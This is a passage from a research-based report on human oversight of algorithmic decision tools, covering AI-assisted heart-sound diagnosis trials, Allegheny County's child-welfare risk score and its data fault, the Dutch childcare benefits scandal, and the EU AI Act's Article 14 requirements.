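When the AI's advice was misleading, people who answered before seeing it got 53.5% of their final answers right, compared with 37.3% for people who saw the advice first. They also copied the misleading advice completely less often, in 26% of cases compared with 47%. They did about as well as a third group that had no AI, so answering first seems to have removed most of the harm. When the advice was good, the two groups' accuracy did not differ detectably (65.2% and 66.2%).

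*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with a system that gradually failed. Of the 48 participants, all described in the paper as physicians, 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were doctors still working under supervision, and only 11 were experienced. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but its advice was actually right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

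Half of the participants saw the advice before they heard each recording. The others listened, gave an answer and rated their confidence in it, saw the advice, and could then listen again and change their answer. Accuracy after advice fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. From the second block onwards, people were more accurate than the system but less accurate than the unaided first answers, so the advice was reducing their accuracy.

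Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two options, so accuracy in that block equals the catch rate. It was 65% for people who saw the advice first and 52% for those who answered first. The published spread of scores implies a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 percentage points for this 13-point gap, so the gap alone could be due to chance. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that making people answer first failed to help than that it did harm. It is also fairly strong evidence against a large benefit, at least in that block.

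After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned the decline in the system's reliability unprompted, three from each group. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed lower reliability, with slightly fewer of them from the group that had answered first.

### Why a first answer may not hold

Weak skill is one possible reason for the failure. Heart sounds are hard to judge, and 46% of participants reported no professional experience. Schlicker and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they took experience and self-rated skill into account, but they had only 11 experienced doctors, so they could easily have missed a difference. Skill can't be the whole explanation, though, because people's unaided answers did not become significantly less accurate as the system failed, and they often gave up answers that were right.

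Participants may have been too unsure of their first answers to defend them. Their confidence in those answers fell over the experiment even though accuracy held steady, and it began falling before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves instead of the system. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar link between confidence and keeping one's own answer in 27 people who solved visual puzzles before seeing an AI's answer. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale went with 42% lower odds of switching to an AI answer that conflicted with their own.

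Giving way can be sensible for someone who believes the advertised accuracy. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time, the system is supposed to be right 96% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the doctor is right is

(0.75 × 0.04) / (0.75 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.96) ≈ 11%.

If the system's true accuracy has fallen to 50%, the probability is 75%, but the doctor can't know this from one recording. Answering first shows that the doctor and the system disagree, but not which of them is wrong.

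The successful experiments gave people more information they could use to challenge a recommendation. People could see the missing ingredient in the photograph of the meal, and the trainee teachers could reread the description of the pupil. The trainees also had to choose both a reason and a plan, while the heart-sound participants recorded only "normal" or "abnormal" and a level of confidence. Asking doctors to record what they heard and when in the heartbeat they heard it might therefore help, but neither experiment tested this.

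The setting was also artificial. The participants had no patient to examine and no other medical information, and the system went from 90% accuracy to 0% within 40 recordings. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have affected the results. The mismatched pictures in the last block may have confused people instead of warning them. A doctor at the bedside would have more chances to find contrary evidence but less time, and the system's fault would probably be subtler.

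### The cost in time and good advice

Making people answer first can lead them to reject good advice as well as bad. Cohen and colleagues told their puzzle solvers that the AI was right about 76% of the time. The solvers were right 37% of the time before they saw its answers and 50% afterwards, although they could have done much better by copying it. All of them answered first, so the experiment doesn't show how much answering first contributed to their reluctance to accept the AI's answers.

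In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors did better consulting an AI before or after making their own assessment. The trial involved 70 American doctors and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss difficult diagnoses. Overall scores were 85% for doctors who consulted the AI first and 82% for those who consulted it second, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who consulted it first scored 8.9 points higher. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so consulting it first mostly meant getting good advice sooner.

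In that trial, the doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The researchers had instructed it to analyse the case independently, but the transcripts suggested that the doctors' answers had influenced its analysis. This makes the AI less useful as a check, because it may repeat the doctor's mistake. A safer design would have the AI produce its answer before it receives the doctor's.

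As with overrides in general, the balance depends on the system's accuracy, p. If forcing raises accuracy by g points when the advice is wrong and lowers it by l points when the advice is right, it helps only if

(1 − p)g > pl.

In the meal experiment, g was 19 and l was about 5, so forcing would help if the system were right less than about 79% of the time. Yan's raw figures put that limit at about 94%. After adjustment for the trainees' earlier scores, the loss on right advice looks closer to four points than one, which lowers the limit to about 80%. Neither estimate is precise. If a system is right 95% of the time, the meal experiment's figures imply that forcing is worthwhile only if avoiding an error after wrong advice matters at least five times as much as avoiding one after right advice.

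The extra time per case can be modest. Doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial took an average of 631 seconds when the AI came first and 688 when it came second, a difference that could be due to chance. When six doctors who did not follow the procedure were excluded, the average with the AI second rose to 723 seconds. The difference of 92 seconds was then statistically significant, and would add about half an hour over 20 cases.

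A hospital could reduce both drawbacks by asking for a first answer only on a random sample of cases. The sample would also make a failing system easier to spot. If the doctor is right 75% of the time and the doctor's and system's errors are independent, as before, the two would disagree in 30% of cases when the system is 90% accurate, 45% when it is 60% accurate, and 75% when it is always wrong. Few people in the heart-sound trial noticed the system's decline for themselves, but software could count the disagreements and alert a supervisor when they became more common. The count would not show whether the doctor or the system had got worse, so somebody would still have to check a few of the disputed cases against confirmed diagnoses.

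## Wrong risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

Staff at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have much more information than the participants in the heart-sound trial, who had little besides a recording and a recommendation. In 2016 and 2017, a software fault gave the hotline staff wrong risk scores for many real families. Researchers later compared the workers' decisions with the scores they should have seen.

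### One score from two models

When someone reports a concern about a child, a call worker decides whether to screen the report out or have the county investigate, which includes a visit from a social worker. The law requires an investigation for some reports, such as those of sexual abuse, but the worker has discretion over most of the rest.

The worker has the caller's account and can look up the county's records on the family, including earlier reports, criminal history and mental health treatment. There can be hundreds of entries, too many to go through systematically on every call. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses them into a score from 1 to 20. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the tool is meant to help the county miss fewer children at risk, make fewer intrusive investigations where maltreatment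 is unlikely, and get screeners to use the data more consistently.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how the original version worked. One model estimated the probability that the county would remove a child from home (a placement), and another estimated the probability that somebody would report the child again (a re-referral). The software converted each probability into a score from 1 to 20 by ranking it against past cases, which were divided into twenty equal groups. It scored every child in the report and showed the worker the highest score. If two children had placement scores of 12 and 17 and re-referral scores of 15 and 9, the worker saw 17.

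The software labelled a report a "mandatory screen-in" if any child in it had a placement score of 18 or more. The worker could still screen the report out, but only with a supervisor's approval. The county wanted to strongly encourage investigation of the highest-risk cases without taking the decision away from staff. A high re-referral score alone did not trigger the label, so a worker could see a re-referral score of 19 on an unlabelled report.

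### The false zeros

Some time after the launch, the county found that live database queries were wrongly returning zeros for counts and yes-or-no facts. The model could therefore score a family with several earlier reports as if it had none. A false zero lowers the score if the input counts towards risk and raises it if the input counts against. Some inputs also differed because the records had changed since the call, for example when staff identified a different adult as the alleged perpetrator.

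A follow-up with the same main title, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), includes counts that show how common the errors were among 10,946 reports:

| Score the worker saw | Reports | Mandatory label missing | Label shown by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 5,836 | 1,682 | 1 |
| Correct | 2,458 | 223 | 7 |
| Too high | 2,652 | 53 | 33 |

Fewer than a quarter of the scores were exactly right. Most errors were small, and only 10% of cases were off by more than five points, but small errors near the limit of 18 removed the label from 69% of the reports that should have had it. The label could be wrong even when the displayed score was right, because it depended only on the placement model.

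### What the workers did with wrong scores

It would be unethical to show hotline staff false scores about real children as an experiment, so De-Arteaga and colleagues treated the fault as a natural experiment, an accident that varies something much as an experimenter might. They recalculated the scores and studied 11,802 reports on which a worker had seen a score and had a choice.

The tool did influence decisions. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after introducing it, but the mix of reports investigated changed. The share investigated rose from 58% to 71% among reports whose recalculated score met the mandatory limit, and fell among those with low and moderate scores.

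Workers did not simply follow the displayed score, though. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the others. These investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since the county later offered services to more than half of the families whose score had been too low, and to 15% of the others. Reports that should have had the mandatory label were about equally likely to lead to an investigation whatever score the worker saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

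Workers mostly did not correct for scores that were too high. Below the top band, they investigated reports with inflated scores about as often as correctly scored reports with the same displayed score. They did better in the top band, where they investigated 57% of the reports given a mandatory label by mistake, compared with 66% of all reports with that label.

That nine-point gap is weak evidence, however, because the later dataset contains only 41 mistaken labels, so the margin of error on the 57% would be about 15 points either way. Fogliato and colleagues also compared reports that had a mistaken label with unlabeled reports that had similar recalculated scores. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high with the mistaken label (p = 0.02, which missed the researchers' stricter threshold of 0.01). Among investigated reports, the odds that the county offered services or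 reopened an earlier case were less than a third as high for those with a mistaken label as for similar reports without one. So workers may have overridden mistaken labels more often than correct ones and still have made some needless investigations because of them, which would be automation bias.

Workers may have treated low and high errors differently because of what they feared most. Most of them see missing an abused child as the worse mistake, so a worrying call can lead them to override a low score more easily than a reassuring call can lead them to override a high one. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite an earlier study of Maryland judges that found the reverse. When calculation errors affected the recommended sentences for violent offences, those judges tended to follow recommendations that were too low and discount those that were too high. Child-welfare workers may also find it easier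 to notice that a low score doesn't fit a long family history than that a high score leaves out something reassuring.

### Noticing an error or just not relying on the score

All of this could have happened without any worker noticing that a score was wrong. The recalculated score came from records that workers could read, so somebody who ignored the tool would also have investigated the underestimated families more often. Before the tool existed, workers were already investigating 58% of the reports that would have met the mandatory limit. Their judgement protected children from the fault, but it apparently didn't lead anyone on the phones to find it. An office that relies on this kind of protection could keep using a broken tool for a long time.

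The recalculated score is also only the prediction the software should have made, and that prediction can still be wrong about a family. If we treat it as the truth, workers overrode 43% of the mistaken labels and about 34% of the correct ones, a ratio of 1.3. About 96% of the labels in the later dataset were correct, so by the rule in the first section, overrides would improve accuracy only if the ratio exceeded 21. By this measure, the workers should have followed every label. But the county expected them to consider things the score left out, so screening out a family with a correct label was not necessarily a mistake.

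The fault was not random either. Fogliato and colleagues compared reports with the same recalculated score and found that the odds of an investigation were 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low. A lower displayed score is hardly a reason to investigate, so these reports must have differed in some other way. The researchers think the families were at higher risk than even the recalculated score indicated, and the odds that a family received services after an investigation were indeed 2.8 times as high.

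Some investigations may have created an apparent underestimate instead of correcting a real one. The recalculation used later versions of the records, and an investigation can add information about the adults in a home, which could have raised the recalculated score. The researchers expect that such changes affected scores much less than the false zeros did, but they could not reproduce the fault to check.

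As in many studies of past decisions, the outcome is also known only for families the county investigated, so the study can't count the children whom workers wrongly screened out. The exact rates depend on how the researchers prepared the data, since the share of reports investigated after the launch is about 45% in the first paper and 57% in the second. The direction of the main result is more certain: workers used information other than the score, and this mattered most when the score was too low.

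### The call, the records and experience

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest three reasons why the workers coped with the wrong scores. The workers had heard the call. They could open the original records, which still contained the correct family history when the software was reading zeros. Many had also learned to screen reports before the tool existed, so they knew how to interpret those records themselves. The study could not test these reasons separately because all three were present throughout.

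Later fieldwork at the same office supports the first two. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors and watched most of them work. By then, a screener made a recommendation on each report and a supervisor made the final decision.

One family's score seemed to be high mainly because the records included the child's father. The screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child, so staff overrode the score. In another case the score was low, but staff decided to investigate because the caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative whose presence was not in the software's data. Screeners also considered why a family had many earlier reports. Separated parents sometimes report each other repeatedly during a custody dispute, and each report can raise the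 score even if the child is in no more danger than before.

The jailed father's absence and the visiting relative are "broken leg" cases, as described in the first section. The software could not take these facts into account even when it worked perfectly, but workers could learn about them from the call. False zeros were faulty inputs, which a worker could correct by reading the original records that the software should have read.

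The third reason is likely to weaken as staff change. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether people hired after the launch would do as well. By the time of the fieldwork, four of the nine screeners had never done the job without the tool, and another was unsure whether they had. Nobody has compared how well screeners with and without that experience catch errors. A county could preserve the skill by having new staff screen reports without a score for their first few months, or by hiding the score on some reports throughout.

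### Race and the decisions workers changed

Workers' knowledge of a family can also affect who gets investigated. Cheng and colleagues studied this at the Allegheny office in 2022. The same team then repeated its analysis with corrected county data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). If the tool had made every decision alone, the county would have investigated 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers using the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points.

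Part of that difference arises because the hypothetical automated policy would have investigated more children overall. Fogliato and colleagues kept the total number of investigations the same and compared reports that involved a Black child with all others. The gap was 15 points for the tool alone and 9 points for workers using it. It had also been 9 points before the tool was introduced, so the workers kept the tool from widening the gap, but the tool did not help them narrow it.

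Workers did not override scores more readily for one group than for the other. Fogliato and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to other information workers considered. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary by the research team, gives the example of a worker who thought a prison term from ten years earlier was no longer relevant.

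A smaller gap does not prove that the decisions were better, and the evidence on accuracy is inconclusive. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the workers. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which is more accurate. They also point out that accuracy was measured on the tool's task, predicting whether a child will be removed from home within two years, while many workers are trying to decide whether the child is safe now. One screener told Kawakami and colleagues that an investigation itself makes removal more likely, because only the agency can remove a child.

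### Would a list of inputs have exposed the fault?

Workers at the hotline saw a score and sometimes a label, but not the reasons for the score or the values used to calculate it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing workers a list of these values could have helped or hurt. If the screen had shown "earlier reports: 0" for a family that the worker knew had six, somebody might have discovered the fault within days. But workers might also have taken the list as an accurate summary of the records and stopped opening them, and then a false zero would have misled them through both the score and the list.

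Comparing a count with a file takes seconds, but the fact-checking experiment suggests that some workers would have opened fewer files. The best display would probably link each value to the record it came from. Software could also have compared the live inputs with the stored records every night, which would have revealed the zeros without relying on a busy screener.

In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) built a display of this general kind for child-welfare screeners. They developed and tested it with staff in a Colorado county that was introducing a similar tool, not in Allegheny. Teams there spent five to ten minutes on a report, much of it weighing facts that raised the risk against facts that lowered it. Sibyl's main screen matches this routine by listing the ten inputs with the most effect on the score, with their values and bars showing how far each raised or lowered it. It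 can also show the inputs that raised the score beside those that lowered it. This avoids a weakness of the hospital readmission display described earlier, which showed only the terms that raised the risk.

The Colorado model was linear. In such a model, the usual way to measure an input's contribution is

contribution = w(x − x̄),

where w is the input's weight, x is the child's value and x̄ is the average value. Suppose each earlier report has a weight of 0.2, the average child has three, and this child has six. The correct contribution is 0.2 × (6 − 3) = +0.6. If a fault turns the six into a zero, it becomes 0.2 × (0 − 3) = −0.6. The display would then list the absence of earlier reports among the facts that protect the child. A screener who had just read the file would have a good chance of noticing, while one who hadn't would find it reassuring. (The numbers are invented.)

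Zytek and colleagues had thirteen screeners look at up to seven past reports each, with real descriptions of the allegations but artificial data behind the scores. The screeners called the list of contributions helpful in 91.8% of their 73 case analyses and a screen for trying out different values helpful in 16.4%. They never chose a general ranking of the model's inputs. These are opinions about usefulness, and the study planted no errors, so it did not test whether screeners would notice a wrong score. The screeners' most common reason for trusting the model was that its score matched their own view, which is a poor way to find out whether the score is right.

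The study did find problems that could hinder checking. The first version listed more than 400 inputs, many with almost no weight. Some repeated the same fact. A child's age, for example, appeared both in years and as a separate entry for each age group, so the age group could appear to matter a great deal while the age in years did not. Twelve data and social scientists who also tried Sibyl reported relying heavily on the model in 46.4% of cases, compared with 15.6% for the screeners. One of these scientists used a score to justify screening out a report without looking at the inputs in detail. People without the screeners' experience, who most need the explanation, may therefore be the least able to use it for checking.

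### Guesswork and pressure to agree

Allegheny County publishes a lot about its tool, but Kawakami and colleagues found that the county deliberately told its own screeners little because it feared they would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted. The screeners worked out some of how the tool worked by guessing scores before running it, and sometimes by running it again without a relative to see how much that person affected the score.

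Many of the workers' conclusions were right, but they wrongly believed that more people in a report always meant a higher score. Additional children actually lowered it. One supervisor ran the tool repeatedly on what seemed to be the same information and saw the score drop from 14 to 7. Without seeing the inputs, the supervisor could not tell whether this was another fault or a legitimate change in the records. Experiences like this made some workers distrust the tool in general.

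Some workers also felt pressure to limit their overrides. Screeners and supervisors knew that analysts held monthly meetings to discuss how often staff overrode the mandatory label. Nobody had told them of a limit, but some felt they had exceeded one in certain months, and some said they occasionally agreed with a score against their own judgement. Overrides also required a written justification, which the designers intended to encourage reflection and collect feedback on wrong scores. Workers found this tedious and rarely got a useful reply. Several described replies that only explained why the score was right, and some had stopped sending feedback.

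Workers could find it hard to notice the score's influence on them. One screener said that the score had never changed a recommendation. But the researchers then watched this person switch from screening out a report to recommending an investigation because the score was high, though not high enough for the mandatory label.

Thirteen people are too few to show how common such pressure was, and they may have remembered the worst exchanges best. But the workers thought they disagreed with the tool less than they used to. If they are right, the 2016 and 2017 figures may overstate how many errors the office would catch later. Counting overrides is reasonable, since a sudden rise can reveal a faulty tool or a careless worker. The analysts would learn more by reviewing the quality of a sample of overrides and a sample of agreements. Staff would then have less reason to think any override counts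 against them.

*Better Together* (2025) describes a newer field experiment elsewhere that built some of the helpful conditions into its routine. Child-protection teams heard the full allegation read aloud before anyone consulted the score. They could look up nearly all the information that the algorithm used, and they had to discuss each report until they agreed on a decision. However, team members did not have to commit to an answer before seeing the score.

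### The tool since 2018

The figures on wrong scores all come from the first version of the tool. A second version replaced it in December 2018, according to Allegheny County (2019). The new version took some account of the type of allegation, as workers had asked, and stopped using public welfare records. This version was in use when Kawakami and colleagues visited.

A website of the Allegheny County Department of Human Services still described the tool as part of call screening in July 2025, as did the department's main page on the subject, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, in October 2026. The main page describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years, which is broader than the removal from home that the models were built to predict. A screener who takes that description literally could give the score too much weight, because some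 children are harmed without being removed, and the county's own decisions partly determine which children are removed.

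## The Dutch childcare benefits score and European law on human oversight

The Allegheny screeners could not see why a family scored high, but they had the caller's account and the original records. Staff who checked childcare benefit claims at the Dutch tax authority also could not see the reasons for a score, and they worked under rules that could leave a claimant owing tens of thousands of euros for a small mistake. The Dutch government resigned over the resulting scandal in January 2021. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets out what people overseeing such a system must be able to do, so the case also shows what the Act would change.

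### How the model selected claims

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs, from a third for high earners to 96% for low-income families. The tax authority's benefits division pays in advance, works out the exact amount afterwards, and reclaims any excess. It began using a risk model in 2013. According to the division's director, the aim was to catch errors early and spare parents large repayments.

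The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) described the model in *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* in July 2020. The division trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect claims. This produced a scorecard that assigned points to a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare provider. Each claim received a risk score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for claims that more closely resembled past incorrect ones. An employee said that staff checked the 100 highest-scoring claims, apparently each month. The division said that staff in principle checked every claim above 0.8, plus the highest of the rest. Low-scoring claims went through automatically.

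One indicator was whether the claimant was Dutch. On the scorecard for May 2018, one nationality code was worth 8 points and the other −1. The director said not being Dutch raised the risk, so the 8 points presumably went to non-Dutch claimants. Claims with missing or unknown nationality also got 8 points. Nationality could not produce a high score by itself, and people with dual nationality counted as Dutch.

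Nationality is relevant to entitlement because foreign claimants must be living in the country lawfully. But the indicator gave the same points to a foreign parent with a valid permit as to one without. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, noted that the model could instead have checked whether the claimant was Dutch, an EU citizen registered with a Dutch municipality, or a citizen of another country with a valid permit. It concluded that the indicator was discriminatory, though it did not find enough evidence of racial discrimination. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) goes further, calling the use of nationality racial profiling. Computable, a Dutch trade publication, reports that the authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million over the handling of nationality data.

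The tax authority said it had used the nationality indicator since 2013, and surviving documents confirm its use from March 2016. It dropped the indicator in October 2018 because retraining showed that nationality no longer helped to predict incorrect claims. In July 2017 it had told the data protection authority that it did not use nationality to select claimants for extra checks. The director corrected this in April 2019.

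Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) says the self-learning model created a "discriminatory loop". This could happen if the training data counted unchecked claims as correct. Suppose two groups each submit 1,000 claims, of which 10% are wrong, and staff check 200 claims from one group and 100 from the other. They will find about 20 errors in the first group and 10 in the second. A model trained on errors per claim submitted will rate the first group twice as risky, while one trained on errors per claim checked will rate the groups the same. The Dutch indicator eventually lost its predictive value, which is some evidence against a loop that kept getting stronger.

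### What the reviewers saw

The tax authority told the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, in writing that employees handling a selected claim did not know why the system had selected it. The regulator also concluded from the division's documents that reviewers could not see which indicators had led to the score.

Reviewers could see the claim, including the claimant's nationality. They could check details against other data, phone the parent, ask for documents or invite the parent to an office. If they were satisfied, they released the claim and the parent received any overdue payments. So they had information from outside the model and the power to depart from its recommendation, but they didn't know what had made the claim look suspicious. If they had known that the cause was, for example, a long distance between home and nursery, they might have settled the matter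 with one phone call.

The scorecard already assigned points to each indicator, so the software could easily have supplied the missing reasons by listing the indicators that added most to the score. A reviewer who saw 8 points for not being Dutch would have known that part of the score did not come from any mistake in the claim. Some reviewers might have objected, but others might have considered it normal, since colleagues in the same division were manually searching for fraud by nationality. The people who maintained the scorecards could see the indicator all along, and it stayed in use for years.

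A manual check was also a poor test of whether the model had been right to flag a claim. Amnesty International reports that a missing signature on the childcare contract, or a late payment of the parent's own contribution, was enough for the tax authority to reclaim all the benefits a family had received. If three in ten of all claims had some fault of this kind, reviewers who looked hard enough would find faults in three in ten of the claims they checked, even if those claims had been selected at random. They might then take these faults as confirmation that the score worked.

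The model was supposed to estimate the risk that a claim was incorrect, and the tax authority did not call it a fraud model. But according to Amnesty International, reviewers could label a parent a fraudster however minor the error. Parents who asked which document was missing or what information was wrong often got no answer. Reviewers could not pass on reasons the model had not given them, but that can't fully explain the lack of answers, because a reviewer who asks for more evidence normally knows what is missing, and the tax authority refused to explain its decisions more generally.

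### The model's share of the harm

Much of the harm came from the rules applied after a claim had been selected. If a parent with the fraud label had to repay more than €3,000, or had received more than €10,000 in a year, the tax authority automatically assumed intent or gross negligence, and the parent could no longer repay in instalments. Poorer families reached these limits more easily because they received larger benefits. Some families lost their homes or jobs, or went bankrupt. The tax authority also had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself, which gave it a reason to reclaim money whether or not the accusations were right.

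The National Ombudsman called the division's enforcement disproportionately harsh in 2017. An official advisory committee later found that the division had deliberately exceeded the limits of enforcement, and in December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the families had suffered an unprecedented injustice.

Staff also selected families without the model. A joint team looked for organised fraud, often by investigating childcare agencies. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the team sometimes looked up risk scores to add to a tip, but did not use the model to choose its cases. According to Amnesty International, suspicions about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led the tax authority to investigate all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. In its summary of the case, the division said it had found no link between nationality and misuse, and that a link to a location was more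 likely.

A rough calculation suggests that the model selected only a minority of the victims. If it sent staff 100 claims every month from the start of 2013 to the end of 2019, it would have sent 8,400 claims, some of which really were wrong. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. But in the division's other description, staff checked every claim above 0.8, with no upper limit, so the number of claims the model selected could be much higher.

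Removing the model would therefore have left the manual searches and the repayment rules in place. With milder rules, a wrongly flagged family would mostly have faced a delayed payment and a request for documents, though foreign parents would still have been more likely to bear this burden. Giving reviewers the reasons for a score would have helped most with this smaller problem, but it would not have protected a parent who really had forgotten a signature.

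### Article 14 and the Dutch reviewers

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to decide whether people are entitled to essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits. A new model like the Dutch one would almost certainly count. Article 14 requires the provider, meaning the organisation that develops the system, to design it so that the people who oversee it are able to:

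- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results;
- stay alert to automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The tax authority built and used its model, so it would have had the duties of both a provider and a user. Another article requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

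The Dutch reviewers fell furthest short in understanding the system. They could not monitor it for unexpected results without knowing which indicators it used. They also saw only the claims it had selected, so they could not learn how often it missed an incorrect claim. Somebody would have had to compare many claims to tell whether it treated foreign parents differently.

Reviewers would also have found it difficult to stay aware of automation bias. A flag without a reason suggests that something is wrong but gives the reviewer nothing specific to rule out. Training could have warned reviewers about the bias, but Skitka's students showed it despite such a warning.

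Reviewers lacked some of the information they needed to interpret the score. A score of 0.8 did not necessarily mean that 80% of such claims were incorrect, and it certainly did not mean that 80% of the claimants had committed fraud. A useful display would have shown how many past claims with a similar score turned out to be incorrect, and how many of those involved more than a small administrative error.

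The Dutch system came closest to meeting Article 14 on overrides, since reviewers could approve a claim despite its score. But the division had already held back the payment by then, so approval stopped further harm but could not undo what the delay had caused. A parent who could not pay the nursery in the meantime might have lost their child's place.

Stopping the model would have been safe and technically simple, because claims it did not select already went through automatically. Knowing when to stop it would have been harder. A reviewer who noticed a run of puzzling flags would have needed to report them to someone with access to the scorecard and the authority to suspend the monthly selection.

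None of these duties applies yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and recruitment, according to the National Law Review. The date for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law is 2 August 2028.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, already gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In a second credit-scoring case, in 2025, it ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how their data led to the result.

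### What the law leaves open

Article 14 requires providers to enable oversight "as appropriate and proportionate". It does not specify how long a reviewer should have for each case or what share of wrong recommendations they should catch. A provider could supply a manual, a list of reasons and an override button without testing whether reviewers notice errors.

*TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, is a guide to practice rather than an interpretation of the law. It calls for standards and metrics to fill this gap. It also recommends regular outside audits, and mentions one that found that police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases.

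A figure like this cannot show whether oversight works. Suppose a system chooses between two options and is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and staff override it in 50. If all 50 overrides fall on errors, staff catch half of the system's 100 errors and accuracy rises to 95%. If staff override at random, they correct about five errors and spoil about 45 correct answers, and accuracy falls to about 86%. Staff follow the system 95% of the time in both situations.

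To tell them apart, an auditor needs cases where the right answer is known. The EDPS describes a method from X-ray security screening, in which software occasionally inserts a picture of a fictional threat and then shows the screener whether they spotted it. A benefits office could mix invented claims into the queue, some of them correct but with a high score, and record how often reviewers clear them. No family would wait for a decision during this test. The invented claims would have to look realistic, because reviewers might behave differently if they could recognise them.

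The paper also lists four conditions for effective oversight, taken from earlier research. The operator needs a means of intervening, the relevant information, the freedom to use both, and "fitting intentions", meaning that they try to protect the people affected. Article 14 covers the means of intervening and much of the information. The duty to assign staff with authority gives the operator formal freedom, but a manager can easily undermine it. In Poland, job centre advisers could formally override a system that sorted unemployed people into three categories of support, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

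Intentions are even harder to regulate. EDPS cites Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used income data to issue debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. Many employees processed the notices without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy. The Dutch requirement that fraud detection pay for itself created a similar incentive. EDPS also cites a study by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that was not, and employees tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A reviewer could therefore have all five abilities on the Act's list and still approve a discriminatory recommendation.

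Recruitment shows another difficulty. The person overseeing a system may see only the end of a long process. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, say that the AI Act gives developers detailed duties but little practical guidance. With staff from an Italian bank, they turned the Act's requirements into a checklist of questions for developers. They imagined a system that extracts information from CVs, converts it into a form that software can compare with the job description, scores the applicants and draws up a shortlist. A recruiter then makes the final decision.

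A recruiter who works from the shortlist can reject a weak candidate on it, but gets no opportunity to notice that the software misread a good candidate's CV and left them out. An employer could address this by having recruiters read a random sample of the applications the software rejected, and the same method would work for low-scoring benefit claims. Article 14 does not specifically require such a sample.

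Punzi and colleagues are more concerned with what the developer can find out. If a recruitment company builds its product on another firm's language model, it is responsible for meeting the duties for high-risk systems but may lack the technical information to show that it does. The employer then gets an incomplete account of the system's limits, and the recruiter gets even less information. The checklist could help a developer work out what to ask its supplier. Punzi and colleagues leave empirical evaluation to future work, so it is not yet clear whether answering the checklist's questions improves oversight.

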